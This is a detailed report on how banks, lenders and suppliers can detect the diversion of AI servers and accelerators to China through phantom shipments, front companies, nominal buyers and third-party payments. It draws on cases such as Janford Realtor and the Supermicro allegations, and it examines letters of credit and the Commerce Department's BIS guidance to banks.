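Tracking would not have stopped the alleged Supermicro diversion, because the tracked journey to Southeast Asia was real. The suspicious journey began afterwards, in different boxes and presumably with different papers. If each server cost $300,000 and weighed 150 kilograms, $510 million of servers would be 1,700 machines weighing 255 tonnes, enough to fill two or three large cargo aircraft.

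Forwarders, carriers and customs officers have to handle freight of that size in the country it leaves. The customs service there could compare a company's imports of servers with exports from its warehouses in the following weeks. Even if the outgoing goods were misdescribed, it could notice that similar tonnages had come in and gone out. A bank in New York has no access to those records, so it depends on customs to make the comparison.

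### Registries of financed invoices

A duplicate-financing registry lets lenders check whether someone has already borrowed against an invoice. The lender enters details such as the invoice number, date, amount and names of the parties. Software turns them into a short code, often called a hash, that is hard to turn back into the original details, so competing banks can take part without showing each other their customers' business. If a second lender enters the same invoice, the codes match and the registry alerts the lenders.

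Banks in Singapore set up a shared registry in 2020, after several commodity traders collapsed with large debts. Such a registry is probably the best defense against the simplest version of the fraud, in which a borrower uses one invoice to borrow from several lenders. It can be cheap to use and does not require anyone to inspect goods.

The registry's main limit is its coverage. It contains only what its members enter, so a loan from a private credit fund or a foreign bank outside the system will not appear. Exact matching also misses invoices whose details differ slightly, so a registry needs to search for near matches. Those searches will produce some false alarms, because a data center may well place two identical orders in one week.

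A registry also accepts an invoice for a phantom shipment if nobody has financed that invoice before. It doesn't help when a buyer pays three invoices from its own account, because no loan is involved. It therefore misses most of the open-account payments that launderers might use.

Unlike oil, servers have serial numbers, which lenders could register along with the invoice. Lenders could then spot a server that appeared in two loans, even if the invoices were different. In the United States, lenders also file public notices of their claims on a borrower's equipment. A new lender can search these notices by the borrower's name before paying out, though a general claim on "all equipment" will not identify particular servers.

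### Site visits

A site visit is the most direct way to find out whether servers exist, but the Supermicro allegations show that it can fail badly when the people under suspicion have time to prepare the room, as they did before the December inspection.

Besides counting boxes and reading stickers, an inspector should therefore choose which machines to examine, open them and have a technician switch them on. A non-working replica would fail this test immediately. A running server can also report the serial numbers of its components, which the inspector can compare with the maker's records. Some of this checking can be done remotely.

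The inspector does not have to test every machine. If a share *d* of the servers are dummies and the inspector picks *n* at random from a large stock, the chance of finding at least one is about:

1 − (1 − d)^n

If 10% of the servers are dummies, testing 30 at random gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If all 2,107 were dummies, the first test would find one. The calculation doesn't hold if the warehouse manager chooses which servers to test, or if the auditor accepts photos of them.

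Inspectors could also mark each machine they examine, or photograph it in enough detail to recognize it later. Some of the dummies from August allegedly returned in December with different labels, so a scratch or a hidden mark might have exposed them.

Servers that are still in boxes are harder to inspect. Owners do store new servers while a data center is being finished, and they may object that opening sealed boxes affects the warranty. The inspector can ask to see the unfinished building and its power contract instead. A server with eight H100 accelerators can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 2,107 such servers would need about 21 megawatts before cooling. The electricity company can confirm whether the site will have that much power.

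Visits are expensive, and a bank that only transfers a payment will rarely have the right to make one. A lender can include that right in the loan contract and have it cover unannounced visits. It should visit more than once, because servers that were present on the day of the loan can be gone a week later.

### Which hardware can be missing without anyone noticing

Loose accelerators and boards suit both phantom shipments and stand-ins. A consignment worth millions fits on a few pallets, so a phantom shipment requires little fake freight. Broken boards can look like working ones, and once boards are installed in servers, an inspector has to open the servers to find them. A lender should be reluctant to accept loose boards as collateral unless the lender has the serial numbers and can test a sample.

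New servers are hard to use in a pure phantom shipment if the bank contacts the maker, but they are the greatest concern for diversion. The maker's records confirm the sale and the first delivery, and a warehouse of convincing replicas can then hide that the machines are gone. Random tests on running servers are the best available check.

Used and modified servers are the best choice for phantom shipments and repeated invoices because the manufacturer's records may end with the first owner. They also make good stand-ins, since a server stripped of its accelerators still has a genuine case and serial number and would pass an inspection that checked only the label. A bank should ask for the previous owner's invoice, and a lender should have the machine switched on.

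Rack-scale systems are hard to fake once the owner claims to have installed them, because they need liquid cooling, heavy power connections and specialist work, and a visitor can ask to see them running. The risk of fraud is higher while the systems are still in crates, when a lender may already have paid out, months before the building is ready.

A reseller can launder money by billing for network switches that it never shipped or by billing for the same switches several times. The maker's serial numbers and the airline's record of the shipment should expose most of these sales if the bank asks for them before it sends the money.

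## Who pays: third-party payments, front companies and nominal buyers

In a third-party payment, someone who is neither the named buyer nor openly connected to it pays the invoice. Suppose a reseller in California sells twenty AI servers to a company in Thailand for $6 million, and the money arrives from a furniture company in Cyprus. The Thai company is the real buyer, the invoice is accurate and the crates contain the servers. A bank could confirm the price, the product name and the shipment and still not know whose money bought the servers.

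A third-party payment requires no false price or description, because it changes nothing that a customs officer could check against the goods. Suppose a Thai company orders hardware from a reseller and the $6 million payment comes from Cyprus. Customs officers see only the Thai order. In an open-account sale, the reseller's bank sees the money arrive from Cyprus but may never see the Thai company's name. The reseller knows who placed the order and where the money came from, but has little reason to ask questions once it has been paid.

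FATF and the Egmont Group write that banks generally know about the risk of third-party payments, but honest sellers may not ask why a stranger has started paying a customer's bills. Auditors and accountants also see such payments but don't report them systematically. The exporter doesn't have to be part of the scheme, and one that would refuse to falsify a price might still accept $6 million from Cyprus without asking why.

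Many third-party payments are legitimate. A parent company may pay for its subsidiary, and a leasing company may buy servers to rent to a data-center operator. An unfamiliar payer is therefore a reason to ask for the lease or the ownership records, which an honest buyer can usually produce within a day or two.

### Fruit, tiles and shell companies

New Zealand's financial intelligence unit looked into one such case after receiving several suspicious activity reports. Over 18 months, New Zealand fruit exporters received about $1.5 million from the Eastern European bank accounts of shell companies, which exist on paper but have no real business. The fruit was real and went to South-East Asia, but the exporters could not explain why companies with no known relation to their customer were paying for it.

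The New Zealand banks had asked for invoices to justify the payments, and they received forged ones describing a sale of ceramic tiles to a company in Eastern Europe. The invoices carried the signature of a manager who did not work for the exporter. The fruit sales needed a false description only to explain the payments to the banks. A bank that knew its customer sold fruit could see that an invoice for tiles was wrong, and a phone call to the exporter would have confirmed it.

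The unit concluded that the payments were part of a larger scheme, potentially worth tens of millions of dollars, that used criminal money to buy goods for resale. FATF and the Egmont Group mention no charges.

### Brokers who pay on the importer's behalf

The Black Market Peso Exchange depends on third-party payment. Currency restrictions in some Central and South American countries make it hard for honest importers to get dollars, while drug traffickers have dollars in the United States and want local currency at home. A broker can supply both. If a Colombian company bought the twenty servers this way, the money would move as follows:

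1. The traffickers give the broker $6 million in cash in the United States.
2. The broker pays the Californian reseller, either directly or after depositing the cash in several bank accounts.
3. The reseller ships the servers to Colombia.
4. The Colombian company pays the broker in pesos.
5. The broker passes the pesos to the traffickers and keeps a commission.

The electronics scheme alleged in the 2020 indictment of six Colombians worked much the same way. The reseller's bank has the best chance of noticing such a scheme, because payments for a Colombian order arrive from people with no visible connection to Colombia. Six million dollars in twenty-dollar notes weighs about 300 kilograms, so the broker would probably need many deposits to pay for one order of servers.

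Belgian authorities have tracked a variation in which cleaning and construction companies take cash from criminal networks, issue invoices for building maintenance and send the money to wholesalers in Asia, who buy merchandise for Belgian retailers. Each company lasts a short time before another replaces it under new managers. A server wholesaler that received money from a cleaning company would have good reason to ask who its customer was.

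China's limits on moving money abroad create a similar demand for dollars. Some laundering organizations in the United States meet it with mirror transfers, in which a customer pays yuan to a broker's associate in China and the broker pays out the same value in dollars in the United States. A covert buyer could in principle pay for accelerators this way, but the dollars might well be drug money. The seller would then receive criminal proceeds even though the buyer's money was lawful, and ordinary anti-laundering checks might catch the payment.

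The main AI hardware cases show little sign of this method so far. Prosecutors in the Janford case below describe wire transfers from China, and Dallas Express reports that Hao Global received more than $50 million the same way.

### Shoppers whose purchases others repay

Surrogate shoppers buy goods for someone else, who gives them the money or repays them. Many serve wealthy people who face customs or currency restrictions at home. The practice, called *daigou* in Chinese, mostly involves luxury goods. Criminal groups can use the same shoppers to distance themselves from a purchase.

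The students whose credit card bills were paid off by suspected launderers were surrogate shoppers of this kind. They bought phones and tablets with their own cards, so a shop that checked whether the payer and the buyer were the same person would have found that they were. The card issuer was better placed to notice the arrangement, because it could see an unrelated company repeatedly paying a student's large bills.

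Accelerators are harder to buy through surrogate shoppers. The 85 A100s that agents found in the Gatekeeper case were worth about $7,800 each, so a shopper might be able to charge one to a credit card, but not an H200 baseboard at $185,000. Makers also sell data-center hardware mostly to businesses. Surrogate shoppers are therefore a realistic concern for second-hand boards and expensive consumer graphics cards, but much less so for servers.

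### Janford Realtor

A front company appears to run one kind of business while hiding the real purpose or owner of its transactions. It can place an order and pay for it from its own account, so the payer and the named buyer match.

In November 2025, US agents arrested four people accused of using a front company in Tampa, Florida, to buy Nvidia accelerators for China. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned and controlled the company, Janford Realtor, LLC, which never took part in a property deal.

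Ho, Li and Jing Chen allegedly found customers in China before placing orders through Janford and another US company (Gerut, 2025, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*). The fourth defendant, Brian Raymond, ran an Alabama distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's accelerators and allegedly supplied some of them.

Prosecutors allege four exports through Malaysia and Thailand. They say that two of them took 400 A100 accelerators to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s.

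The group allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that the group made nearly $4 million, but the Justice Department describes the wires as funding for the scheme. At the Gatekeeper value of $7,800 each, 400 A100s would cost about $3.1 million, so the group may have spent most of the money on hardware.

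A wire from China to a Florida property company might not look unusual to a bank, since foreign buyers pay for houses that way. The outgoing payments were probably more suspicious, because a property company has little reason to send large sums to an electronics supplier. Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney in the case, called Janford's exports "a round peg in a square hole", FOX 13 reported.

Ho also tried to rename the company "Janford AI Solutions Realty" in May 2025, after the alleged exports of A100s had ended. The new name would have made the purchases a little easier to explain, but a bank should be wary of a customer that changes its name to suit goods it has already been buying.

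### When lawful money counts as laundering

Ho faces nine counts of money laundering, Raymond faces seven, and all four defendants are charged with conspiring to launder money. The Justice Department does not allege in its announcement that the $3.89 million came from crime, and US law may not require it to.

The main federal laundering statute, section 1956 of title 18 of the US Code, contains several offences, and most of them concern the proceeds of crime. Section 1956(a)(2)(A) is different. It requires a prosecutor to prove two things:

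- The defendant moved money, or tried to, between the United States and another country.
- The defendant intended to promote a "specified unlawful activity", meaning one of the crimes that the statute lists.

Smuggling goods out of the United States is on that list. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, calls this offence international "promotional" money laundering, as opposed to "concealment" laundering, which hides where criminal proceeds came from.

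Suppose a company in Shenzhen earns $1 million from honest sales and wires it to Tampa so that a front company can buy accelerators and smuggle them out. Sending the money for that purpose can be laundering, even though it was earned legally. Sending it to buy an apartment would normally be lawful.

The alleged Janford payments fit this offence well, because the money came from abroad to fund illegal exports. The department did not identify the subsection in its announcement, so that reading is an inference. Prosecutors usually charge one count per transfer, which would mean that Ho's nine counts cover nine payments. Each laundering count carries a maximum of 20 years in prison, compared with 10 for each smuggling count.

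A US bank therefore needs to know what a customer's money is for as well as where it came from. A transfer alone rarely shows its purpose, and the bank doesn't have the messages and witnesses that prosecutors can use to prove intent.

### Nominal buyers in Thailand and Singapore

A nominal buyer lends its name to an order for goods that someone else will use. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China in the names of Thai companies.

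English ran a technology reseller in Georgia. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, he ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, supposedly for a company in Thailand. Six hundred of them contained accelerators that needed an export licence to be shipped to China. English allegedly signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he transferred more than $20 million in partial payment.

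The size of the order is uncertain. *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, an article in the IT trade publication CRN, cites a December 2023 purchase order for 232 servers at $61,788,560. That is about $266,000 per server, compared with $227,000 in the larger order, so the document may show a revised version of that order or one part of it. The $20 million would be about 12% of the larger total or a third of the smaller one.

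The seller, which CRN identifies as probably Supermicro, became suspicious when English asked it to copy Zheng and Kelly into an email discussion of the coming compliance review. It replied that Zheng's company was in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. The chip maker, evidently Nvidia, then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. The seller put the order on hold and refunded the money. English allegedly tried again in April 2024 with a second Thai company and 500 more servers, but that order also failed.

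According to CRN, the part-payment came from English's company. Resellers normally pay their suppliers themselves, so a mismatch between the payer and the Thai buyer would not have been suspicious. The reseller's bank would have learned more by checking whether any deposit had arrived from Thailand. Neither CRN nor the Justice Department says where the $20 million came from.

Agents later found messages about the orders on Kelly's phone. When Kelly passed on a request for details of the company's customers and revenue, English allegedly replied that he had faked them weeks earlier. Kelly also drafted a message seeking a "pass through partner for customers in China", and Zheng told him to remove every mention of China. But English had also said he wanted it in writing that nothing illegal was going on, which could help his defence.

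The court papers were criminal complaints, which come before an indictment, although CRN calls them an indictment. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that in May 2026 prosecutors still had until June to decide on formal charges.

Nvidia told CRN that the case showed its review process "works well". FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a think-tank brief prompted by the Supermicro indictment, argues the opposite. Who did the checking may explain the difference between the cases. The Thai orders failed after the chip maker looked for the end user itself, whereas people inside the seller allegedly helped Company-1 get through its reviews. An anonymous tipster also sent screenshots of the emails to the Bureau of Industry and Security in early 2024, so Nvidia's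 process was not the only safeguard.

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would receive or use the equipment. Two allegedly worked together in 2024, and the third allegedly lied to a supplier about the end user in 2023. Prosecutors valued the transactions at $390 million. K. Shanmugam, then law minister, said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia, and that the final destination was still unclear.

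For a fraud charge of this kind, prosecutors have to show that the accused deceived the supplier, but they do not have to prove a breach of US export rules, that the money was criminal or that the price was false. This makes the charge useful to a country that does not enforce US export controls. It also makes the supplier's written questions about the end user valuable as evidence, even if the answers are false.

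### Comparable procurement networks

Governments under sanctions have long used intermediaries to buy restricted goods. FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) covers the financing of weapons of mass destruction, including the financing of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its working definition includes raising or moving funds for that purpose, whether or not the funds come from crime. A covert buyer of accelerators may also be using legal funds, so these procurement networks are a closer match for such a buyer than most laundering schemes are.

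The networks that FATF describes use intermediaries in third countries and hide who owns the companies involved. Federal prosecutors allege a simple example in *United States of America v. Xiangjiang Qiao*, an indictment in the Southern District of New York. Between 2019 and 2022, an employee of a Chinese graphite manufacturer allegedly used the company to make transactions through the US financial system for the benefit of a purported Iranian entity. A bank that screened the names on those payments might have seen only the manufacturer's.

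Most countries have weak defences against such networks. By April 2025, FATF and its regional partners had assessed 194 countries and territories on their rules for financial sanctions under UN resolutions against proliferation. Only 26 complied fully, and 89 complied partly or not at all. Just 16% were implementing the sanctions with high or substantial effectiveness.

Some governments told FATF that they faced little risk because they were far from sanctioned countries or did not trade with them. FATF objects that this overlooks intermediaries in third countries. A government could easily make the same mistake with accelerators if it sees no direct exports to China but companies in its territory buy servers for Chinese customers.

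The ratings are only indirect evidence about AI hardware, because they concern UN sanctions. A bank in Southeast Asia could follow all of FATF's rules on proliferation and still have no duty to enforce American controls on a chip bound for China.

### Matching payers to buyers

Payer-to-buyer matching compares the name on the transfer with the name on the invoice. The check is inexpensive and software can do most of it, but it can flag a payment only when the names differ and the person checking can see both.

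| Arrangement | Buyer on the invoice | Where the seller's money comes from | Who is best placed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated payer | The real buyer | A company with no open connection to the buyer | The seller, or a bank that asks for the invoice |
| Peso exchange | The real importer | A broker's accounts in the seller's country | The seller and the banks that take the broker's deposits |
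| Front company | The front company | The front company, using a hidden customer's money | The front company's own bank |
| Nominal buyer with a reseller | The nominal buyer, or the reseller | The reseller | The supplier, if it contacts the buyer directly, and the reseller's bank |
| Surrogate shopper | The shopper | The shopper's card, which someone else pays off | The card issuer |

Matching should work well against the New Zealand type of payment, especially if the seller does it. A server reseller could state in its contracts that it accepts money only from the buyer or from a payer whose connection to the buyer it has confirmed, which would be only a small inconvenience to an honest customer.

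Checking that the payer matches the buyer doesn't reliably expose a front company, because the company can pay for orders in its own name. Janford could have passed this check on every order. A bank has to look at who sent money to the company shortly before it bought the hardware. The seller's bank can't see that transfer if the front company banks elsewhere, so the front company's own bank is best placed to check.

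### Checking whether the purchase suits the business

In a business-profile check, a bank compares transactions with the customer's stated line of work. FATF and the Egmont Group list several warning signs, such as a new company that grows very fast, unexplained payments from third parties, and an established company that suddenly enters an unrelated sector. One IT company in their report quickly became a distributor of bulk pharmaceuticals. They caution that honest general traders also deal in many kinds of goods.

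That caution matters more for AI hardware because many companies have recently moved into it. Bitcoin miners have turned their sites into AI data centers, and property developers build data centers and sometimes equip them. A rule that flagged every property company buying accelerators would produce many false alarms. But a developer with a real project can name its site, power supplier and tenants, which a company with a false office address would struggle to do.

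The bank should confirm those details with someone other than the customer. The alleged messages between Kelly and English suggest that a website, a slide deck or revenue figures prove little. A call to the Thai company, using a number from a public register, would be better evidence than any document the reseller supplied. But if the Thai company were part of the scheme, it would confirm the order, so the bank would still need to ask how the company planned to pay for the servers and use them.

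### What the payment message adds

FATF's Recommendation 16 sets out what information must accompany a payment. FATF revised it in June 2025, and countries have until the end of 2030 to apply the changes. For most cross-border transfers above $1,000 or €1,000, the payment message will have to include the payer's name, account number and address, and a company's official identifier if it has one. The revision also calls for checks that the payee's details match the account receiving the money.

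Better data about the payer would help the reseller's bank assess the $6 million from Cyprus. The bank could use the identifier to find the furniture company in a register, see when it was founded and perhaps learn who owns it. The bank would have reason to question a payment from a company set up three months earlier with no connection to Thailand. The payee check would add almost nothing, because the reseller is the intended recipient.

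The required data do not include the buyer on the invoice, the goods or the end user. Modern payment messages have an optional "ultimate debtor" field for the party on whose behalf the account holder is paying. An honest leasing company could use it to name its customer, but someone hiding a customer can leave it blank, as many honest payers do. The revised rule should make unrelated payers easier to identify, but it will do little against a front company that gives its own name and address accurately.

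### From a single board to a billion-dollar order

Third-party payment is very hard to detect in purchases of a few thousand dollars. A surrogate shopper can buy a second-hand accelerator with a credit card, and neither the seller nor its bank has much reason to ask who will pay off the card. The method is harder to use for large volumes. At one $7,800 board per card, matching Janford's alleged 400 accelerators would take 400 cards and many willing shoppers, and the repayments would form a pattern that card issuers could detect.

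Front companies suit orders worth tens of thousands to a few million dollars. Payments of that size are ordinary for a small business account, and the supplier may not investigate the buyer closely. The best check is the company's business profile, provided that the bank compares incoming and outgoing payments. If Janford's bank had asked why the company was making its first large payment to an electronics supplier, Janford would have needed a convincing answer before any accelerators shipped.

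A covert buyer placing an order worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars usually needs a nominal buyer that looks able to run a data center. Few companies can put down a $20 million deposit, so the source of the money is worth tracing even when the payer is the named buyer. For orders this large, the supplier's end-user check is probably stronger than any check a bank can make, as long as the supplier contacts the buyer directly and keeps its sales staff out of the review.

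In the largest schemes, the payer can be a substantial company with its own accounts. According to the Justice Department, the FBI alleges that the defendants in the Supermicro case used a "pass-through company" to hide their real customers. That company, Company-1, spent about $2.5 billion in two years, or roughly $3.4 million a day. Its daily spending was close to the total that Janford allegedly received from China. Checking that the payer matched the buyer would have raised no alarm. But Company-1 had to get the money from somewhere, and the bank that held its accounts could see who was sending it.

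## What banks can check under each method of payment

A company's bank can see who sends the company money, but how much it learns about the goods depends on the method of payment. This section illustrates the differences with the earlier example of a manufacturer in California that sells twenty AI servers to a data-center company in Portugal for $6 million.

*Trade Finance Principles* (2019), by the Wolfsberg Group, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) and the Bankers Association for Finance and Trade (BAFT), describes what banks should check under each method of payment. The Wolfsberg Group is an association of thirteen global banks, and the ICC publishes the rules for letters of credit. The principles are industry guidance rather than law, and each bank decides how closely to check a customer based on the risk it sees.

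### Letter of credit

The table follows the two banks from the Portuguese company's application to the payment.

| Step | Documents the bank holds | What it compares and screens | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer applies to its bank | The application, the customer's file and anything else the bank asks for | Compares the goods, quantity, value and seller with the buyer's usual business; screens all names, countries and ports | Whether the buyer will run the servers itself |
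| The seller's bank receives the letter | The letter of credit | Confirms that the letter is authentic; screens the names in it | What the buyer's business really is |
| The seller presents its documents | Invoice, packing list, air waybill and any others the letter requires | Compares them with the letter and with one another; screens any new names | What is in the crates, and whether a convincing document is genuine |
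| The banks pay | Payment instructions | Screens the names, including any bank that was not part of the deal before | Where the servers go after delivery |

The buyer's bank has the most freedom when the buyer applies for a letter of credit. It can ask who will use the servers and where, and it can refuse the application. Once it issues the letter, it has promised to pay. According to the Wolfsberg Group, ICC and BAFT, only a match on a sanctions list would then let it stop payment, although some countries' laws also allow it to do so for fraud.

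The seller's bank may know neither company, because the buyer's bank often picks a bank it already works with in the seller's country. If the seller's bank only passes on the letter of credit, then under the principles it need only screen the manufacturer's name for sanctions.

Both banks follow ICC's Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits (UCP 600). Under article 5, banks deal with documents "and not with goods, services or performance". Under article 14, as reproduced in the legal database Trans-Lex, banks must examine the documents and decide "on the basis of the documents alone" whether they appear to meet the letter of credit's terms. Banks have up to five banking days to do so.

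The rule exists so that the seller can count on being paid even if the buyer later complains about the servers, and so that bank staff do not have to judge whether a server works.

The documents do not have to match word for word. The invoice must describe the goods as the letter of credit does, but UCP 600 lets the other documents use general terms. An air waybill for "computer equipment" would therefore be acceptable with an invoice for AI servers. Under a similar ICC standard, details in copies of transport documents need not be identical to those in other documents but must not conflict with them. If the packing list gave a weight of 3,000 kilograms and the waybill gave 1,800, the bank could refuse to pay because the figures conflict.

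But the buyer can waive a discrepancy, and a buyer who colludes with the seller will want to. An honest company expecting twenty servers would ask why 1,200 kilograms were missing. The principles list waivers given in advance as a risk indicator, along with missing transport documents and letters of credit that the parties keep amending or routinely cancel.

Banks are unlikely to get a new rulebook soon. ICC asked its national committees whether to replace UCP 600, and 21 rejected a revision, including those of Japan, Germany, Switzerland and the UK, according to GTR's *Banking Commission to focus on education after vote against rulebook revision*. China and Singapore, which both matter in the hardware trade, voted for reform. Instead of revising the rules, ICC has adopted an action plan for 2026–2027 focused on interpretation and education.

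### Documentary collection

In a documentary collection, the manufacturer's bank can compare the invoice, packing list and air waybill with one another and with what it knows about the manufacturer. It has no letter of credit to check them against, because neither bank has agreed in advance what the documents must contain. For that reason, the Wolfsberg Group, ICC and BAFT consider a detailed examination unlikely to be productive.

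The ICC's separate rules for collections do not require banks to review the contents of the documents. Under the principles, however, both banks should screen the names, countries and goods, and the seller's bank should consider whether the order suits its customer.

Neither bank has promised to pay, though, so either can decline the transaction if it gets no reasonable answer to its questions. With a letter of credit, the buyer's bank gives up most of that freedom when it issues the letter, weeks before it sees an invoice.

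A collection gives the manufacturer almost no protection when servers are sent by air, so a bank has reason to question its use. The buyer and manufacturer may have the same owner, in which case they would not need protection from each other.

### Open account

On open account, the banks usually see only a "clean payment", a transfer without trade documents. They can screen the names in the payment message, and their monitoring software can compare the amount with the account's past activity. They do not know whether the $6 million paid for servers or furniture unless the message includes a description or they ask.

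A bank learns more if it finances the sale. Suppose the Portuguese buyer has 60 days to pay, but the manufacturer wants its money sooner and sells the $6 million invoice to its bank. At an annual interest rate of 6%, the bank would pay about $5.94 million now and collect the full $6 million from the buyer later. The bank then holds the invoice and could lose money if the sale is invented.

Even so, the bank fully checks only the manufacturer, which is its customer. For the Portuguese company, the principles suggest collecting a name and perhaps an address, then screening against sanctions lists and the bank's own list of names that have caused concern. In another version, a large buyer arranges early payment for its suppliers, and the bank fully checks the buyer but does only the lighter checks on the suppliers. A covert buyer would therefore get the least scrutiny when only the seller is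 the bank's customer.

The estimate that about 80% of trade is on open account comes from the Wolfsberg Group. The group applies it to all world trade, while FATF and Egmont Group apply it to the international trade that financial institutions process. The same percentage is unlikely to be exactly right for both totals. The Wolfsberg principles mention the figure in passing without citing a source, and it was already in use in 2019, so it is best read as a rough sign that banks see no documents for most trade.

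Payment terms for AI hardware may differ from the average. Hsu's second order and English's alleged order both involved large payments before delivery. These two orders are a poor sample of all hardware sales, but sellers of scarce hardware can often demand such terms.

To a bank, an advance payment looks much like a payment on open account, since both are transfers between two companies, but the documents it can ask for differ. A company paying on open account should already have received the servers, so it can produce an air waybill and a customs entry. Neither document exists yet when a company pays in advance, so the bank can ask for the contract or the pro forma invoice and has to remember to request the other documents after delivery.

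### Recognizing controlled hardware

A bank that sees an invoice may still not realize that the goods need an export licence. The Wolfsberg Group, ICC and BAFT argue that banks can rarely judge this, because trade documents seldom describe a product in enough detail and bank staff lack the technical knowledge. They write that banks would have to replicate "comprehensive scientific research facilities" to employ the necessary specialists. They believe that buyers and sellers should work out whether a sale needs a licence, and that government agencies are better placed than banks to verify the answer.

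Banks have an interest in keeping their duties narrow, and this argument is weaker for accelerators than for dual-use goods in general, because only a few companies design accelerators and they sell them under well-known model names. A bank could keep a list of the restricted models and search invoices for them without understanding how a chip works. The search would miss relabeled goods but would find an order like Hsu's.

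The principles also recommend that governments provide lists of dual-use goods that banks' software can read, run help desks that answer technical questions quickly, and publish the names of companies that have been refused export licences. Publishing these names would be particularly useful for AI hardware, because a bank that knew a company had been refused a licence for accelerators would look much harder at that company's next order through a reseller.

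For most customers, banks rely on the file they build when a company opens an account. It records what the company trades, with whom, in which countries and roughly how much each year. Banks typically review the file every one to three years, depending on the risk. That is slow for this market. Company-1, the buyer in the Supermicro case, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in two years, and all of those purchases could have fallen between two reviews. The principles recommend an earlier review when a transaction reveals new information. A company's first order for accelerators would be a sensible time for one.

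### Warning signs that an honest start-up also shows

In March 2021, the FATF and the Egmont Group published a list of risk indicators for trade-based money laundering, based on a sample of the data they gathered for their 2020 report. They caution that a single indicator may not justify suspicion, and that banks cannot observe some indicators without outside data. Many of the indicators also fit legitimate young cloud companies.

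Suppose an honest start-up in Portugal is eight months old and has six employees. It has raised $3 million from investors and borrowed $4 million, and it spends $6 million of that on twenty servers, which it will keep in rented space in another company's data center. The table shows how nine of the indicators apply to this start-up.

| Indicator | Would the honest start-up show it? | What the bank could check |
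|---|---|---|
| A new company makes large trades in a field that is hard to enter | Yes, with its first order | The investment and loan agreements |
| It has few staff for the volume of goods | Yes, because the data center's owner provides power, cooling and security | The contract for the space |
| Its purchases exceed its means, and sudden transfers from others pay for them | Yes, when the investment and the loan arrive | Who the investors and the lender are |
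| Money passes quickly through its account and leaves a small balance | Yes, when it pays for the servers | Whether the payment matches the loan's stated purpose |
| Its registered address is one that many companies share | Quite possibly, if a company-formation agent set it up | The delivery address for the servers |
| Someone other than the recipient of the goods pays for them | Possibly, if the lender pays the manufacturer directly | The loan agreement |
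| Its activity rises fast and then stops | Yes, on the buying side, since it may not order again for a year | Whether customers start paying it |
| It has no regular payroll, running costs or tax payments | No, or only for the first month or two | Wages and rent leaving the account |
| Its contracts or invoices describe the goods vaguely | No, because it needs an exact configuration | The model and configuration on the quotation |

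The start-up could show seven of the nine signs. Two of them, the sudden transfers and the small balance, can come from the same loan, so a bank that only counted signs would count one event twice. The payroll and the product description distinguish honest from dishonest companies better but still imperfectly, because a covert buyer may employ a few people and, like Hsu, order hardware by its real name.

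Income is a better test once the servers are running. If each server holds eight accelerators, the start-up has 160 to rent out. At a hypothetical price of $3 an hour each, and with customers using them 60% of the time, they would bring in about $207,000 in a 30-day month. The bank should see that money arrive from several customers and regular payments go to the data center. If the servers have gone elsewhere, a hidden customer could send payments that look like rent, but the bank could then ask who the customer is and what it uses the servers for.

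The list fits resellers less well. One indicator is an unreasonably low profit margin, such as selling goods at or below the purchase price, which may reveal a launderer who cares only about moving money. But a reseller that diverts accelerators would probably earn an unusually high margin, since sellers in China have quoted several times the ex-factory price for a B300 server.

### The US Commerce Department's guidance

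A US bank also has to consider export control law, which it can break without exporting anything. "Every export – every single one – has a related financial transaction," said Matthew Axelrod, then the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, in an October 2024 BIS press release. The release accompanied *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024), which explains how a bank can violate the rules this way.

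General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to finance or otherwise service goods under US export control while knowing that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. "Knowledge" includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, and the government can infer it if a bank consciously disregards or deliberately avoids facts. The rule applies even when the money is lawful, so it covers purchases by the covert buyer whom ordinary laundering checks miss.

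BIS applies the prohibition to banks of any nationality in any country, so a bank in Southeast Asia could face a US case if it knowingly financed diverted servers. *Commerce's BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Export Control Compliance*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says the guidance appears to be the first formal indication that BIS could bring enforcement actions directly against banks. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes in *BIS guidance expands export control compliance expectations for financial institutions* that BIS adopted no new regulation but implied a significant expansion of banks' obligations.

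BIS recommends checks at three times:

- Before accepting a customer, and regularly afterwards, the bank compares its name with the government's lists of restricted parties. If a listed customer exports controlled goods, the bank asks it to certify that it has adequate controls.
- After processing payments, the bank reviews them for warning signs. BIS does not expect it to do this in real time, because banks usually lack the information.
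- During a cross-border payment that is likely to involve an export, the bank screens the parties in real time, but only against certain lists.

Those lists cover people BIS has barred from exporting, named military-intelligence organizations in ten countries, and part of the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a licence to receive certain goods. The part banks should screen includes many Chinese companies involved in supercomputing and AI. If a name matches, BIS recommends that the bank hold the transaction until it establishes that the export is authorized or falls outside the rules.

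Real-time screening covers only the parties the bank already knows in the ordinary course of business, such as the sender and recipient in the payment message, and the bank does not have to request more names. Screening would catch a listed company that paid for servers itself, but a payment from Janford Realtor to an electronics distributor would have gone through unless either name was on a list.

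The later review could do more. BIS names four warning signs that a bank should resolve before it handles further transactions with the same parties:

- A customer refuses to give details of the end user, the intended use or the company's owners.
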